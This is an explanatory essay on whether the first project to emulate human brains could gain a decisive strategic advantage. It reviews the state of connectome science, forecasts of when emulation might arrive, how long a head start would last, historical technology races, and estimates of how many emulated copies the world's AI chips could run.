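# Decisive strategic advantage from being first to emulate human brains

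## What is brain emulation, and what would count as a decisive strategic advantage?

Brain emulation, also called whole brain emulation or mind uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. The software would reproduce the workings of that brain closely enough to behave as the person would, with the same memories, skills and blind spots. Each running instance is called an emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's, and the best models of worms and flies reproduce only a few behaviours.

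Brain emulation matters to strategy because emulated workers, unlike people, could be copied easily. A state or firm that had emulated one good engineer could, given enough computers, have a thousand of them the same afternoon. Several writers have argued that the first to develop emulation might use this labour to outproduce and eventually overpower everyone else. Because there is no emulation to observe, both sides rely on argument, modelling and historical analogy. Laboratory evidence is mainly about whether and when the technology will work.

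### From a preserved brain to a running program

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation, according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

Scanning starts with a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and human proofreaders correct the places where it has split one cell in two or merged two into one. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses, the junctions where one cell influences another. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough for this purpose is about one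 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The images filled 1.4 petabytes, and the first release included 104 proofread cells out of roughly 16,000. They estimate that a whole human brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes, or two million petabytes, and that imaging it within a decade would take some 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

Translation means turning the map into equations. The simplest common model of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming signals, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of ions through separate stretches of the cell. Both kinds contain adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each synapse. Most of these numbers can't be read from the images, because electron microscopy shows a cell's shape but reveals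 little about the receptors and channels that determine how strongly a signal acts. In small animals, modellers fill the gap by recording living neurons and tuning the equations to match. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible. Modellers would instead have to learn from small animals how structure and molecules predict a neuron's behaviour, and then apply what they learned to the scan of a dead human brain.

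The last step requires computing on a very large scale. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors. Their simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a biological brain. They had to guess the wiring from MRI scans, so the simulation tested the hardware but did not show whether anyone could reproduce a brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word emulation for a model that produces behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, which excludes models that only match outward behaviour. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report no memory of it. The distinction matters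 in practice because an emulated expert is valuable mainly for work on problems that the original never wrote about.

### Why a mind in software could be duplicated

The economist Robin Hanson, in an essay for the magazine *Extropy* (1994), compared brain emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. A programmer can port software without understanding it if she understands the language it is written in. Engineers might likewise copy a mind if they knew how synapses and cells behave, even if they knew little about how the brain as a whole is organised.

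Most of what makes emulations strategically interesting follows from the fact that an emulation's state at any moment is a very long list of numbers, which record the wiring, the strength of each synapse and the current activity. An operator who can read out the list can save it. A saved state used to make copies is called a template. Loading it onto a second machine creates a second emulation, which starts out identical to the first but soon differs as the two have different experiences. The copy needs no childhood or training. If an emulation breaks down, the operator can restore an earlier state. Hanson's *Extropy* essay describes a case where this might become routine: minds that have run for hundreds or thousands of subjective years may go mad or stop learning, so owners would keep returning to a younger save. Faster hardware speeds up an emulation, and one running at five times real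 time lives through five subjective hours in each hour on the clock. An operator can delete an emulation by stopping the program and erasing its state, which is technically trivial but raises an ethical question, since the emulation behaves like a person.

The copies would not necessarily be obedient, because a new copy has all the original's opinions, including those about being copied and put to work. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

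### What would count as winning

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", as quoted by a participant in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online discussion of his book. Under this definition, a state could have such an advantage without using it. Using it might create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its rule. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government, and it might interfere in daily life a great deal or hardly at all.

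People often confuse this outcome with two lesser ones. The first is a large commercial lead. A firm selling emulated labour might become the richest company in history and still answer to a government that could tax it or seize its machines. One estimate discussed in Grace's reading group was that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would leave the project with only a modest share of world output, and that after a thousandfold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm was to start taking theirs. Another participant objected that a project need not own most of the economy if it could control the armies.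 Neither argument is backed by data, but both treat wealth and military force as separate things and imply that someone would have to convert one into the other.

The second lesser outcome is military superiority, for which there is a debatable historical case. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Joshua Fox suggested in the same discussion that it could have used those years to dominate the world. The reply was that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany, and that the ruin of a few more cities would not have defeated it. Nobody can settle that dispute, but the monopoly ended after four years and left the United States very strong but without control of the world. Grace added that even if the country could have taken over the world, no small group inside the bomb programme could have.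 This point applies directly to emulation projects.

Lasting control requires more than either. The leader must stop rivals from catching up, or make it irrelevant if they do, and must also survive its own coups and quarrels. For brain emulation, the advantage begins with a head start, the time between the first project's usable emulation and the nearest rival's. The advantage is temporary unless the leader uses that time to secure one that lasts after the rival has emulations too.

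### How the idea developed

Hanson's 1994 essay was about labour markets. He predicted that emulations willing to copy themselves would drive wages down towards subsistence, but said little about who would be first. He also assumed that designed AI, meaning AI built by engineering and training, would prove harder than copying a brain. Progress in AI since then has badly undercut that assumption. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom treated the technical side as an engineering problem in their 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which listed the levels of detail at which one might have to model a brain. Late that year, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single project could gain a large lead over the rest of the world, and Carl Shulman joined the debate, using emulations as the test case. In a 2010 paper on "superorganisms", Shulman then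 argued that groups of related emulations, whose members accept deletion for the group's shared aims, could outcompete everyone else. Bostrom's book combined these ideas and treated emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence.

### Where the science stands in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later nobody has emulated the worm, as sceptics often point out. This is partly because the wiring doesn't fully determine how the neurons affect each other. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from any synapse. The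 neurons are also hard to record. The best recordings capture about half of them, because the worm bends and twists faster than tracking software can follow. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, covers 136 neurons in a simulated body that zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

The FlyWire consortium's map of an adult female fruit fly's brain contains 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a model with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and a single free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. They set that parameter so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced the right activity in one motor neuron that extends the proboscis. They then compared the model with experiments on real flies, mostly on feeding and grooming, and 91% of its 164 predictions were correct. That is a high score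 for a model with one free parameter, and it is the best evidence so far that a wiring map captures much of how a brain functions. However, the evidence is about two well-studied circuits. The model also leaves every neuron silent until something stimulates it, and it omits the slower chemical signals that change a fly's mood and appetite.

In March 2026 a San Francisco company put this brain model into a virtual body and released a video of the fly walking to food, pausing to groom and starting to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the loop, which repeats every 15 milliseconds:

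1. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model computes its response.
3. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and passes it to controllers that move the limbs.
4. The movement changes what the fly senses next.

Engineers at Eon Systems use only a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons in a real fly, and they chose by hand how strongly those few affect turning and speed. The walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. Vision has little influence on behaviour so far. Eon also lists internal state, plasticity and learning as largely missing.

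Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded within weeks by attaching a simulation of the worm's wiring to a fly's body and training the combination until it walked, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A convincing walk is therefore poor evidence that the correct brain is controlling the body. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, suspected that even a random network might have done as well in Eon's set-up, and Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The earlier tests of the brain model without a body still stand, but the video adds little to them.

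Much the same happened in September, after Google publicised a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia campus and others, in Januszewski and Jain (2026), *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Within days, hobbyists were showing models of fly brains that seemed to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demos with available code, found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded, "We have not uploaded flies." These models are at most partial emulations, which are working models of some part or function of a brain.

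### The missing rules of learning

The most serious gap in these models for the strategic question is that their synapses stay fixed at the strengths the modellers gave them. In a living brain, activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others within minutes, and over days and weeks neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. Long-term memory depends on these changes, which are called plasticity. In a fixed model, activity can circulate for a while, which allows a kind of short-term memory, but it leaves no trace once it dies down. A person emulated in this way would presumably resemble a patient who cannot form new long-term memories, and who can hold a conversation but not recall it an hour later. An owner could restart such copies for short tasks, but they couldn't learn a new job or carry a research programme forward over months, except to the extent that they could work from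 notes.

Mapping the brain's wiring is largely a matter of money, and the cost is falling. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Learning rules are harder to map because nobody has a good way to observe them. To find out how a synapse changes, researchers need to know its state before and after, and the activity that passed through it in between, for a great many synapses of many types. A scan shows only one moment, because the instruments with fine enough resolution work on dead tissue and destroy it. Experiments on neurons in a dish do yield rules, but it is unclear how far these hold in a behaving animal. Plasticity also responds to sleep, stress, hormones and many signalling molecules. Chemists have identified at least 500 peptides in the mouse brain, and sensors exist for only a few of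 them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on plasticity even for the larval zebrafish, one of the easiest animals to study.

Small errors in the learning rules would also compound, making an emulation drift further from the original with every subjective month. Running it faster would bring the drift on sooner. Small errors in firing thresholds, by comparison, may only make it think a little oddly. But the learning rules are probably similar from person to person, so a project that worked them out once could reuse most of the answer, although it would still have to scan each new brain's wiring.

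### When it might arrive

Schons (2026), the project lead of the 2025 report, gives the fullest published timeline in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Schons argues that a viable emulation needs a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, hormones and other modulating systems, and plasticity, and notes that no existing model has all four.

| Target | Estimated date | Estimated cost | Stated margin of error |
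|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | 3 to 8 years away | about $100 million | none given |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

The later rows depend on success in the first. The estimates are informed guesses, drawn from trend lines and dozens of conversations with experts. The human figure looks optimistic even on the essay's own numbers, because Schons extrapolates from current equipment costs that the first human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars. The Allen Institute also puts human emulation a few decades away, but one of its scientists worked on the report, so its estimate is not really independent. Bostrom's book had suggested very roughly the middle of the century.

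Faster AI might shorten the wait. Schons doubts it would help much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue and the chemistry can't be rushed. That seems right for staining and imaging, but less so for proofreading, once the largest expense in mapping a brain, where a Google tracing tool has already cut human labour about eightyfold.

The late-2040s date is also for the first human models, which Schons expects to be generic because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to build one. The strategic argument needs a model of a particular person, because a power seeking dominance would want that person's training, memories and loyalties, which a generic brain lacks. Schons gives no date for a model of a specific individual.

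## How long a head start would the first project have?

How soon a rival could match the first human emulation is a separate question from when the first will arrive, and it depends largely on whether scanning, modelling or computing is ready last. The winner will have that last technology and its rivals won't, so how fast they catch up depends on how quickly they can get it. The winner can also do more with its lead if scanning or modelling comes last, because computers usually get cheaper while the project waits.

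*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a summary of a talk Sandberg gave with Shulman, makes the general argument about designed AI. If the software turns out to be easy, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the largest machines can barely run it, leaving little computing power for copies. If the software turns out to be hard, computers will keep improving after they are powerful enough, and by the time someone finds the right program there will be hardware for a great many copies at once, a surplus called a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that the transition would be gradual if AI arrived early and abrupt if it arrived late, and he added that emulation would face the same problem if neuroscience delayed it. The argument fails if computing stops getting cheaper before the software works.

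### If computing comes last

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, expects plenty of warning if laboratories can scan a human brain and turn the scan into a model before anyone can afford to run it, because emulations of smaller animals would already show that the method works. Anyone could then estimate from the price of processors when a human emulation would become affordable.

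The project that spent the most would probably finish first. If the price of computing halves every two years, a project with half the leader's budget would be two years behind, and one with a tenth would be nearly seven years behind. A rival government could close either gap by spending more.

The leader would also gain very little in its first month, when its whole budget would buy one emulation running at real time. It could start earlier with a slower emulation, but one running at a hundredth of real time would experience only about seven hours in a month. A head start of several calendar years could therefore be worth little at the beginning.

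### If scanning comes last

In this case computers are plentiful and the models already work on animals, but nobody has imaged a whole human brain in enough detail. Rivals would again have years of warning from the animal emulations and from the scanning plant, whose tens of thousands of microscopes would be hard to hide.

Once the first scan is finished, the project can make as many copies as its computers can hold. Thousands might be running within the first month, though Sandberg points out that they might all come from a few brains. A rival that began an equally fast scan a year later would finish a year later, however good its scientists were, unless it stole the leader's scan file. Knowing the leader's method would help the rival much less than it would if the rival were held back by a missing idea rather than by scanning time.

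### If modelling comes last

There would be the least warning if the last obstacle were understanding how to turn a scan into a working mind. Sandberg suggests that a breakthrough could come while most people thought the field had stalled. Hardware would also be plentiful by then. If hardware prices halved every two years, a budget that once covered one emulation would cover 32 after ten years and about a thousand after twenty. The project could start them all in the first month after the breakthrough.

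Rivals would be surprised, but they would have little left to build. They might already own scans and computers and lack only some equations and methods, which one defector could explain. The first project's head start could be a few weeks if that knowledge leaked, or several years if it didn't.

The sudden breakthrough may be the least realistic part of this scenario. Finding the missing rules of learning seems to depend more on many measurements than on a single insight, and researchers would try their models on flies, fish and mice before people. Schons's timeline has years between the mouse and the human. Rivals would then have considerable warning even though modelling came last, and hardware would still be plentiful when the models worked.

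Something like that order now seems the most likely. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies better experimental data as the main need, ahead of hardware or algorithms. A memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, likewise lists scanning and modelling (which it calls "functionalization") as the remaining requirements. According to the McGovern Institute, however, many neuroscientists think that mapping and understanding the brain's circuits is beyond current computing power as well as current technology.

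An overhang would not automatically benefit the winner, however, because in the first month a project can use only the computers it owns, rents or seizes. A state or a large AI company might have enough to exploit a modelling breakthrough immediately, while a brain research institute would have to look for machines, which would probably attract attention.

### Sandberg's 2014 forecast

Sandberg's model was an attempt to put probabilities on these cases. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that a computer draws the uncertain quantities at random many times over and counts the results. He generated 100,000 scenarios. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of its parts does:

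arrival date = the latest of (computing date, scanning date, modelling date)

The program picks at random the level of detail that an emulation needs, centred on models of electrical activity within neurons, and this sets the computing power required. It then draws a budget between one million and one billion dollars, and a curve for future computing prices fitted to historical data. The computing date is when that budget first buys enough computing power to run one emulation in real time. Serious work on scanning begins at a random point within thirty years and takes about ten more, with a standard deviation of ten. Modelling begins at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of thirty years, because Sandberg thought it the hardest part to predict.

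In half of the successful scenarios, emulation arrived before 2064. The middle half of arrival dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Computing was the last technology to be ready in 56% of the successful scenarios, modelling in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough.

Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first one became possible. When computing was the last technology to arrive, the answer was always between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the budget had only just become sufficient. When scanning or modelling came last, the most typical scenarios gave up to about a thousand. In a few scenarios, where brains turned out to be simple and the breakthrough came late, the number reached the billions. Sandberg did not know how seriously to take those cases, and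 the figures also don't account for the need to manufacture that many processors.

The ranking of bottlenecks is sensitive to assumptions about computing. When Sandberg used an older set of computing prices, modelling was the last to arrive in 51% of scenarios and computing in 32%. When he assumed that computing would improve at a constant exponential rate, the median arrival date for emulation moved to 2115 and computing was nearly always last. Sandberg himself described the predictions as largely a combination of his own guesses. His billion-dollar ceiling for computing also looks low for a project of national importance, and raising it would make computing less likely to arrive last. The model is most useful for showing how much the number of early copies depends on the order of arrival, and its dates deserve less weight.

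### Would it be safer to arrive early?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. Rivals and governments could then respond while emulations were still few and expensive. This conclusion follows from the overhang argument and is about as strong as that argument.

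They also concluded, more tentatively, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, since this would increase the initial population of emulations. Presumably, a large stock of scans would let many different people start running at once, so that no single template dominated. But if scanning comes early, modelling comes last, and then the breakthrough may be sudden and the hardware plentiful. More variety among the first emulations might therefore leave less time to adjust to them, so it makes sense that they called this prediction dependent on the scenario.

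### Hanson's close race

In his November 2008 blog post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expected the leader in the race to be about a year ahead at most. The post is reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

In Hanson's scenario, few investors will put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1% chance of success, but once the price of such a project falls below a billion, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and the news attracts enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many fundamentally different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals would be using similar methods and could quickly adopt the successful one.

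The first emulation is probably too expensive to be of much use. Its makers look for shortcuts in the simulation, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expected costs to fall easily by several factors of ten, then more slowly through many small improvements. A project starts selling emulations when they cost substantially less than the wages of some profession, even though sales increase the risk of leaks. Regulators and customers take months or years to accept the product. By then, the group that made the first emulation may have lost the lead to one better at production or marketing. Hanson allowed that a leading nation might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but did not think it could take over the world.

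He based this mainly on how easily information had spread in earlier transitions. Humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had learned. Farmers and manufacturers had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them.

The number of competitors also matters, though, as Bostrom points out in his book, less than one might expect. Suppose projects work independently and their finishing dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The average gap between first and second is then about 3.4 years with two projects, 1.6 years with ten, and 1.3 years with thirty. With dozens of competitors, the lead would therefore be roughly what Hanson expected, and leaks would shorten it.

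Shulman objected that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, partly because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from Germany more successfully. He also doubted that the leading project would sell early, because a sale would put its monopoly at risk and it could make the technology far more valuable by improving it in private first. In the discussion led by Katja Grace, Christiano took a view closer to Hanson's, that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. The early sales Hanson described are plausible for a firm with impatient investors, but much less plausible for a military project, which can rely on its budget and has reasons to keep quiet.

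### How a short lead could grow

Bostrom replies that even in a close race, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. In his example, an AI takes twelve months to progress from human level to strong superintelligence. Progress is slow for the first nine months. Then the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and progress is very fast for the last three. A leader with a six-month head start finishes when its rival is only at month six, three months short of the fast stretch. The leader is then overwhelmingly stronger for a while, even though both projects were developing at the same time.

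AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* discusses the objection that everyone else will be accelerating as well, and acknowledges that several leading nations always kept one another in check during the Industrial Revolution. But if the rate of progress rises with the level already reached, a rival that follows the same path six months later falls further behind before it catches up. Whether the first emulation project's lead would grow this way depends on whether emulated researchers can produce such an acceleration. If they can't, a six-month lead remains equal to six months of progress at the ordinary rate.

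### What earlier races can show

Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, 16 July 1945 | USSR, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 22 November 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite | USSR, 4 October 1957 | US, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
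| Human spaceflight | USSR, 12 April 1961 | US, 5 May 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months |

These cases suggest that a determined rival with comparable resources usually catches up within months or a few years, often with the help of spies. A one-year lead in emulation would be ordinary, but a twenty-year lead would be very surprising. But six races between the same two countries are not enough to estimate a probability, and none of these technologies could do research or train its own successors.

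The gaps also depend on what one counts. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in August 1953, and counting that test would cut the hydrogen bomb's lag to nine months. The first American in space did not go into orbit, and John Glenn, the first American who did, flew ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, the best parallel is the atomic bomb, because the industry behind it was harder to copy than the physics. The historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a shortage of uranium and a ruined industrial base slowed the Soviet project most. If the last step is an insight, a closer parallel is public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers worked out in the early 1970s and kept secret. Academics independently found the two main methods and published them in 1976 and 1978, so secrecy alone had preserved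 a lead of several years.

Leaders have also been bad at judging their own leads. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet programme would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, but it took less than four. Gordin attributes part of the confusion over such forecasts to vagueness about whether having the bomb meant understanding it, testing it or possessing a stockpile. For emulation, the equivalent milestones might be the first sane conversation, the first copy that costs less than a human worker and the first thousand copies. A project could easily reach the first milestone a year before its rival and the last a year after it.

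## How many copies could the first holder run, how fast and at what cost?

How long a project takes to get from its first emulation to its thousandth depends mainly on its computers. Duplicating the file is trivial, but every running copy needs its own share of hardware:

number of copies = computing power the project controls ÷ computing power one emulation needs

Analysts can estimate the available computing power fairly well from chip makers' sales. Estimates of the computing power needed to run one emulation differ by a factor of tens of thousands, because nobody knows how much of a brain's detail an emulation can leave out.

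### What one emulation needs

A brain simulation advances in small steps, commonly a tenth of a millisecond each. At each step, the computer updates the voltage of every neuron and the state of every synapse. A human brain has far more synapses than neurons, perhaps 170 trillion, so most of the computation goes into updating synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation needed for a fairly detailed emulation, with five compartments to each neuron and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. Updating one synapse takes about eight operations, but the emulation updates 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. The whole brain therefore needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, 98% of them for synapses.

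Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, but only on the dense grids of numbers that AI models use. The brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so a simulation would have to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second. At that rate, one emulation would need about 209,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone.

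Moving data is even harder. A chip has to fetch a synapse's state from memory before updating it, and doing this for every synapse at every step would take several hundred thousand to a million H100s, even if the chips reused much of the data they fetched. Schons calls this the "memory wall" and considers it the main computational bottleneck in brain simulation today.

### From a million chips to 20,000

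A rough estimate from 2026 lowers the requirement to between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, mostly by avoiding unnecessary updates. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so if a simulation updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, almost all of those updates happen when no signal has arrived. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how far its state has decayed since the last signal. This takes about 100 operations, compared with 80,000 for a second of constant updating.

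The whole simulation speeds up by much less than this suggests, perhaps 10 to 50 times. The chips must still update every neuron at every step, and sending signals to scattered memory addresses slows the chips down. The 10-to-50 range is partly guesswork, because published tests cover only networks small enough to fit on one chip.

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 saves more time and some space. The chips can then keep up with the arithmetic and data traffic, so storage becomes the limit, because each synapse's state has to stay in fast memory even while the synapse is idle. The model that Zanichelli and colleagues costed has no long-term plasticity. Adding it roughly doubles the state of each synapse, bringing the total to about 3.5 petabytes at 16 bits. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation fills about 40,000 of them.

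The lower figures depend on pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses.

| Case | Memory | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour, at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The middle row, the estimate's central case, looks somewhat optimistic for present hardware because nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after pruning. If the variables that govern learning must stay at 32 bits, an unpruned emulation would need about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. Schons also estimates 20,000 graphics processors for a human-scale model, but that figure is for the simplest kind of neuron and a simulation that still spends most of its time moving data, so it only weakly supports the central case.

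At the central figure, running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio of power to chips, an emulation would draw about 17 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain.

Emulation could also require far more computing power. In Sandberg's model, it is unlikely ever to be feasible if it takes more than about 10^33 operations a second, roughly what simulating the brain's proteins would require, so the first holder could probably run no copies at all.

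### How fast a copy could run

The machine has 100 microseconds to finish each step at real time, 20 at five times real time, and 10 at ten times. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes around 11 microseconds. At five times real time, this leaves about nine microseconds for processing the synapses and exchanging signals, and all the chips must finish before any can start the next step. At ten times real time, updating the neurons alone would take longer than the 10 microseconds available. The 2026 estimate therefore puts the maximum speed at about five times real time.

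A rich project could raise that ceiling a little by spreading the same brain over 40,000 chips. Each chip would then have half as many neurons to update, and ten times real time might become possible at double the price. But extra chips don't make messages travel faster. At a hundred times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as one round trip across the network, so that speed would need a different kind of hardware.

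These figures are projections, and actual simulations are much slower. The Fudan simulation, the closest anyone has come to a human-scale model, ran at roughly a hundredth of real time. According to Schons, it covered only about five minutes of brain time, and its neurons averaged 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. An emulation at five times real time would have to run several hundred times faster than the Fudan simulation, with more synapses and with learning switched on.

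Even a modest gain in speed is valuable because it shortens steps that have to follow one another, which extra copies can't do. Suppose an engineering project would take ten years, including three years of such steps. Extra copies can shorten the other seven years almost to nothing, but the project will still take at least three. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A single team working five times faster would finish the whole project in two years, and many such teams could finish it in about seven months. An emulation running five times faster can also learn a new trade in a fifth of the time, and the owner can then copy the trained version.

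Running emulations faster doesn't speed up work that has to happen outside the computer, such as growing cells or testing a metal part until it cracks. In a one-year head start, no single emulation would get more than about five subjective years of thought. That is a useful lead, but far less than the centuries that a speed-up of several hundred times would allow.

Running a copy at up to about five times real time adds little to the cost, because the chips that hold the brain in memory have spare computing capacity. An owner would presumably run every copy close to that limit. Each subjective hour would then cost about $8,000, still about 40 times the cost of employing a senior specialist for an hour.

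### How many the world's chips could support

The 2026 estimate took its figures for the world's stock of AI chips from the AI 2027 forecast: 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Later data support the first two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, because chips take months to install. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. If 16 million were running at the end of 2025, the same growth would give about 42 million at the end of 2026. The 2027 figure depends on that pace continuing.

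If each copy needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, the world's stock of 40 million could run 2,000 emulations, and a project with 1% of the stock could run 20. If those 20 ran at five times real time and worked eight hours of each subjective day, they would do the work of about 140 full-time employees. The computing would cost around $7 billion a year. A project might well pay that to copy an irreplaceable expert, but 140 employees is only the staff of a medium-sized laboratory.

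One per cent may be too low a share for the likeliest leaders, though. At 20,000 chips per copy:

- Colossus 2 could run about 74 emulations.
- OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could run 85.
- The roughly five million that Google owned by then could run 250.

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that could requisition all of these companies' share could run about 1,400 of the 2,000 emulations, but it would have to shut down nearly everything else the companies use that computing power for. Small holdings scattered around the world would be much less useful, because the chips running one emulation need to be close together. A signal in optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres in 100 microseconds.

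The division also counts chips by their arithmetic, but memory limits how many emulations they can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do, so a new chip with twice the arithmetic of an H100 and the same memory counts as two H100s but holds no more synapses than one. If chip designers keep adding arithmetic faster than memory, the stock will support fewer emulations than the division gives.

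A larger problem is that these estimates assume 2026 hardware, and the first emulation will probably come much later. Schons expects the first human models in the late 2040s at the earliest. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Twenty years at that rate would cut the cost of an emulation from $40,000 an hour to about $210, close to what a senior specialist costs now. At five times real time, each subjective hour would cost about $40. This would not require better software, but memory would have to get cheaper as quickly as arithmetic. If the stock of chips grew by 25% a year, far more slowly than at present, after twenty years it would support over 170,000 emulations, and 1% of it would support about 1,700.

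If advanced AI instead does most of the remaining neuroscience and emulation arrives within a few years, the first holder would have to use something like today's chips. It could then run only dozens or hundreds of copies, unless it found a way to run them with much less computing power.

### If a brain's useful work is much cheaper

A simulation that follows every synapse may use far more computation than it needs to reproduce a person's thinking. In a 2020 review of the evidence, Joe Carlsmith's central estimate was that matching the human brain's abilities takes 10^15 operations a second. That is about 1/14,000 of what the detailed model needs before any savings.

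The number of copies the first holder could run depends on which of a chip's circuits can run the emulation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, which would be enough for two copies. If the emulation has to run on the chip's general-purpose circuits, each copy needs 15 H100s.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents per copy | Copies on the whole 2026 stock | Copies on 1% of it |
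|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model, no pruning | 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Detailed model, moderate pruning | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
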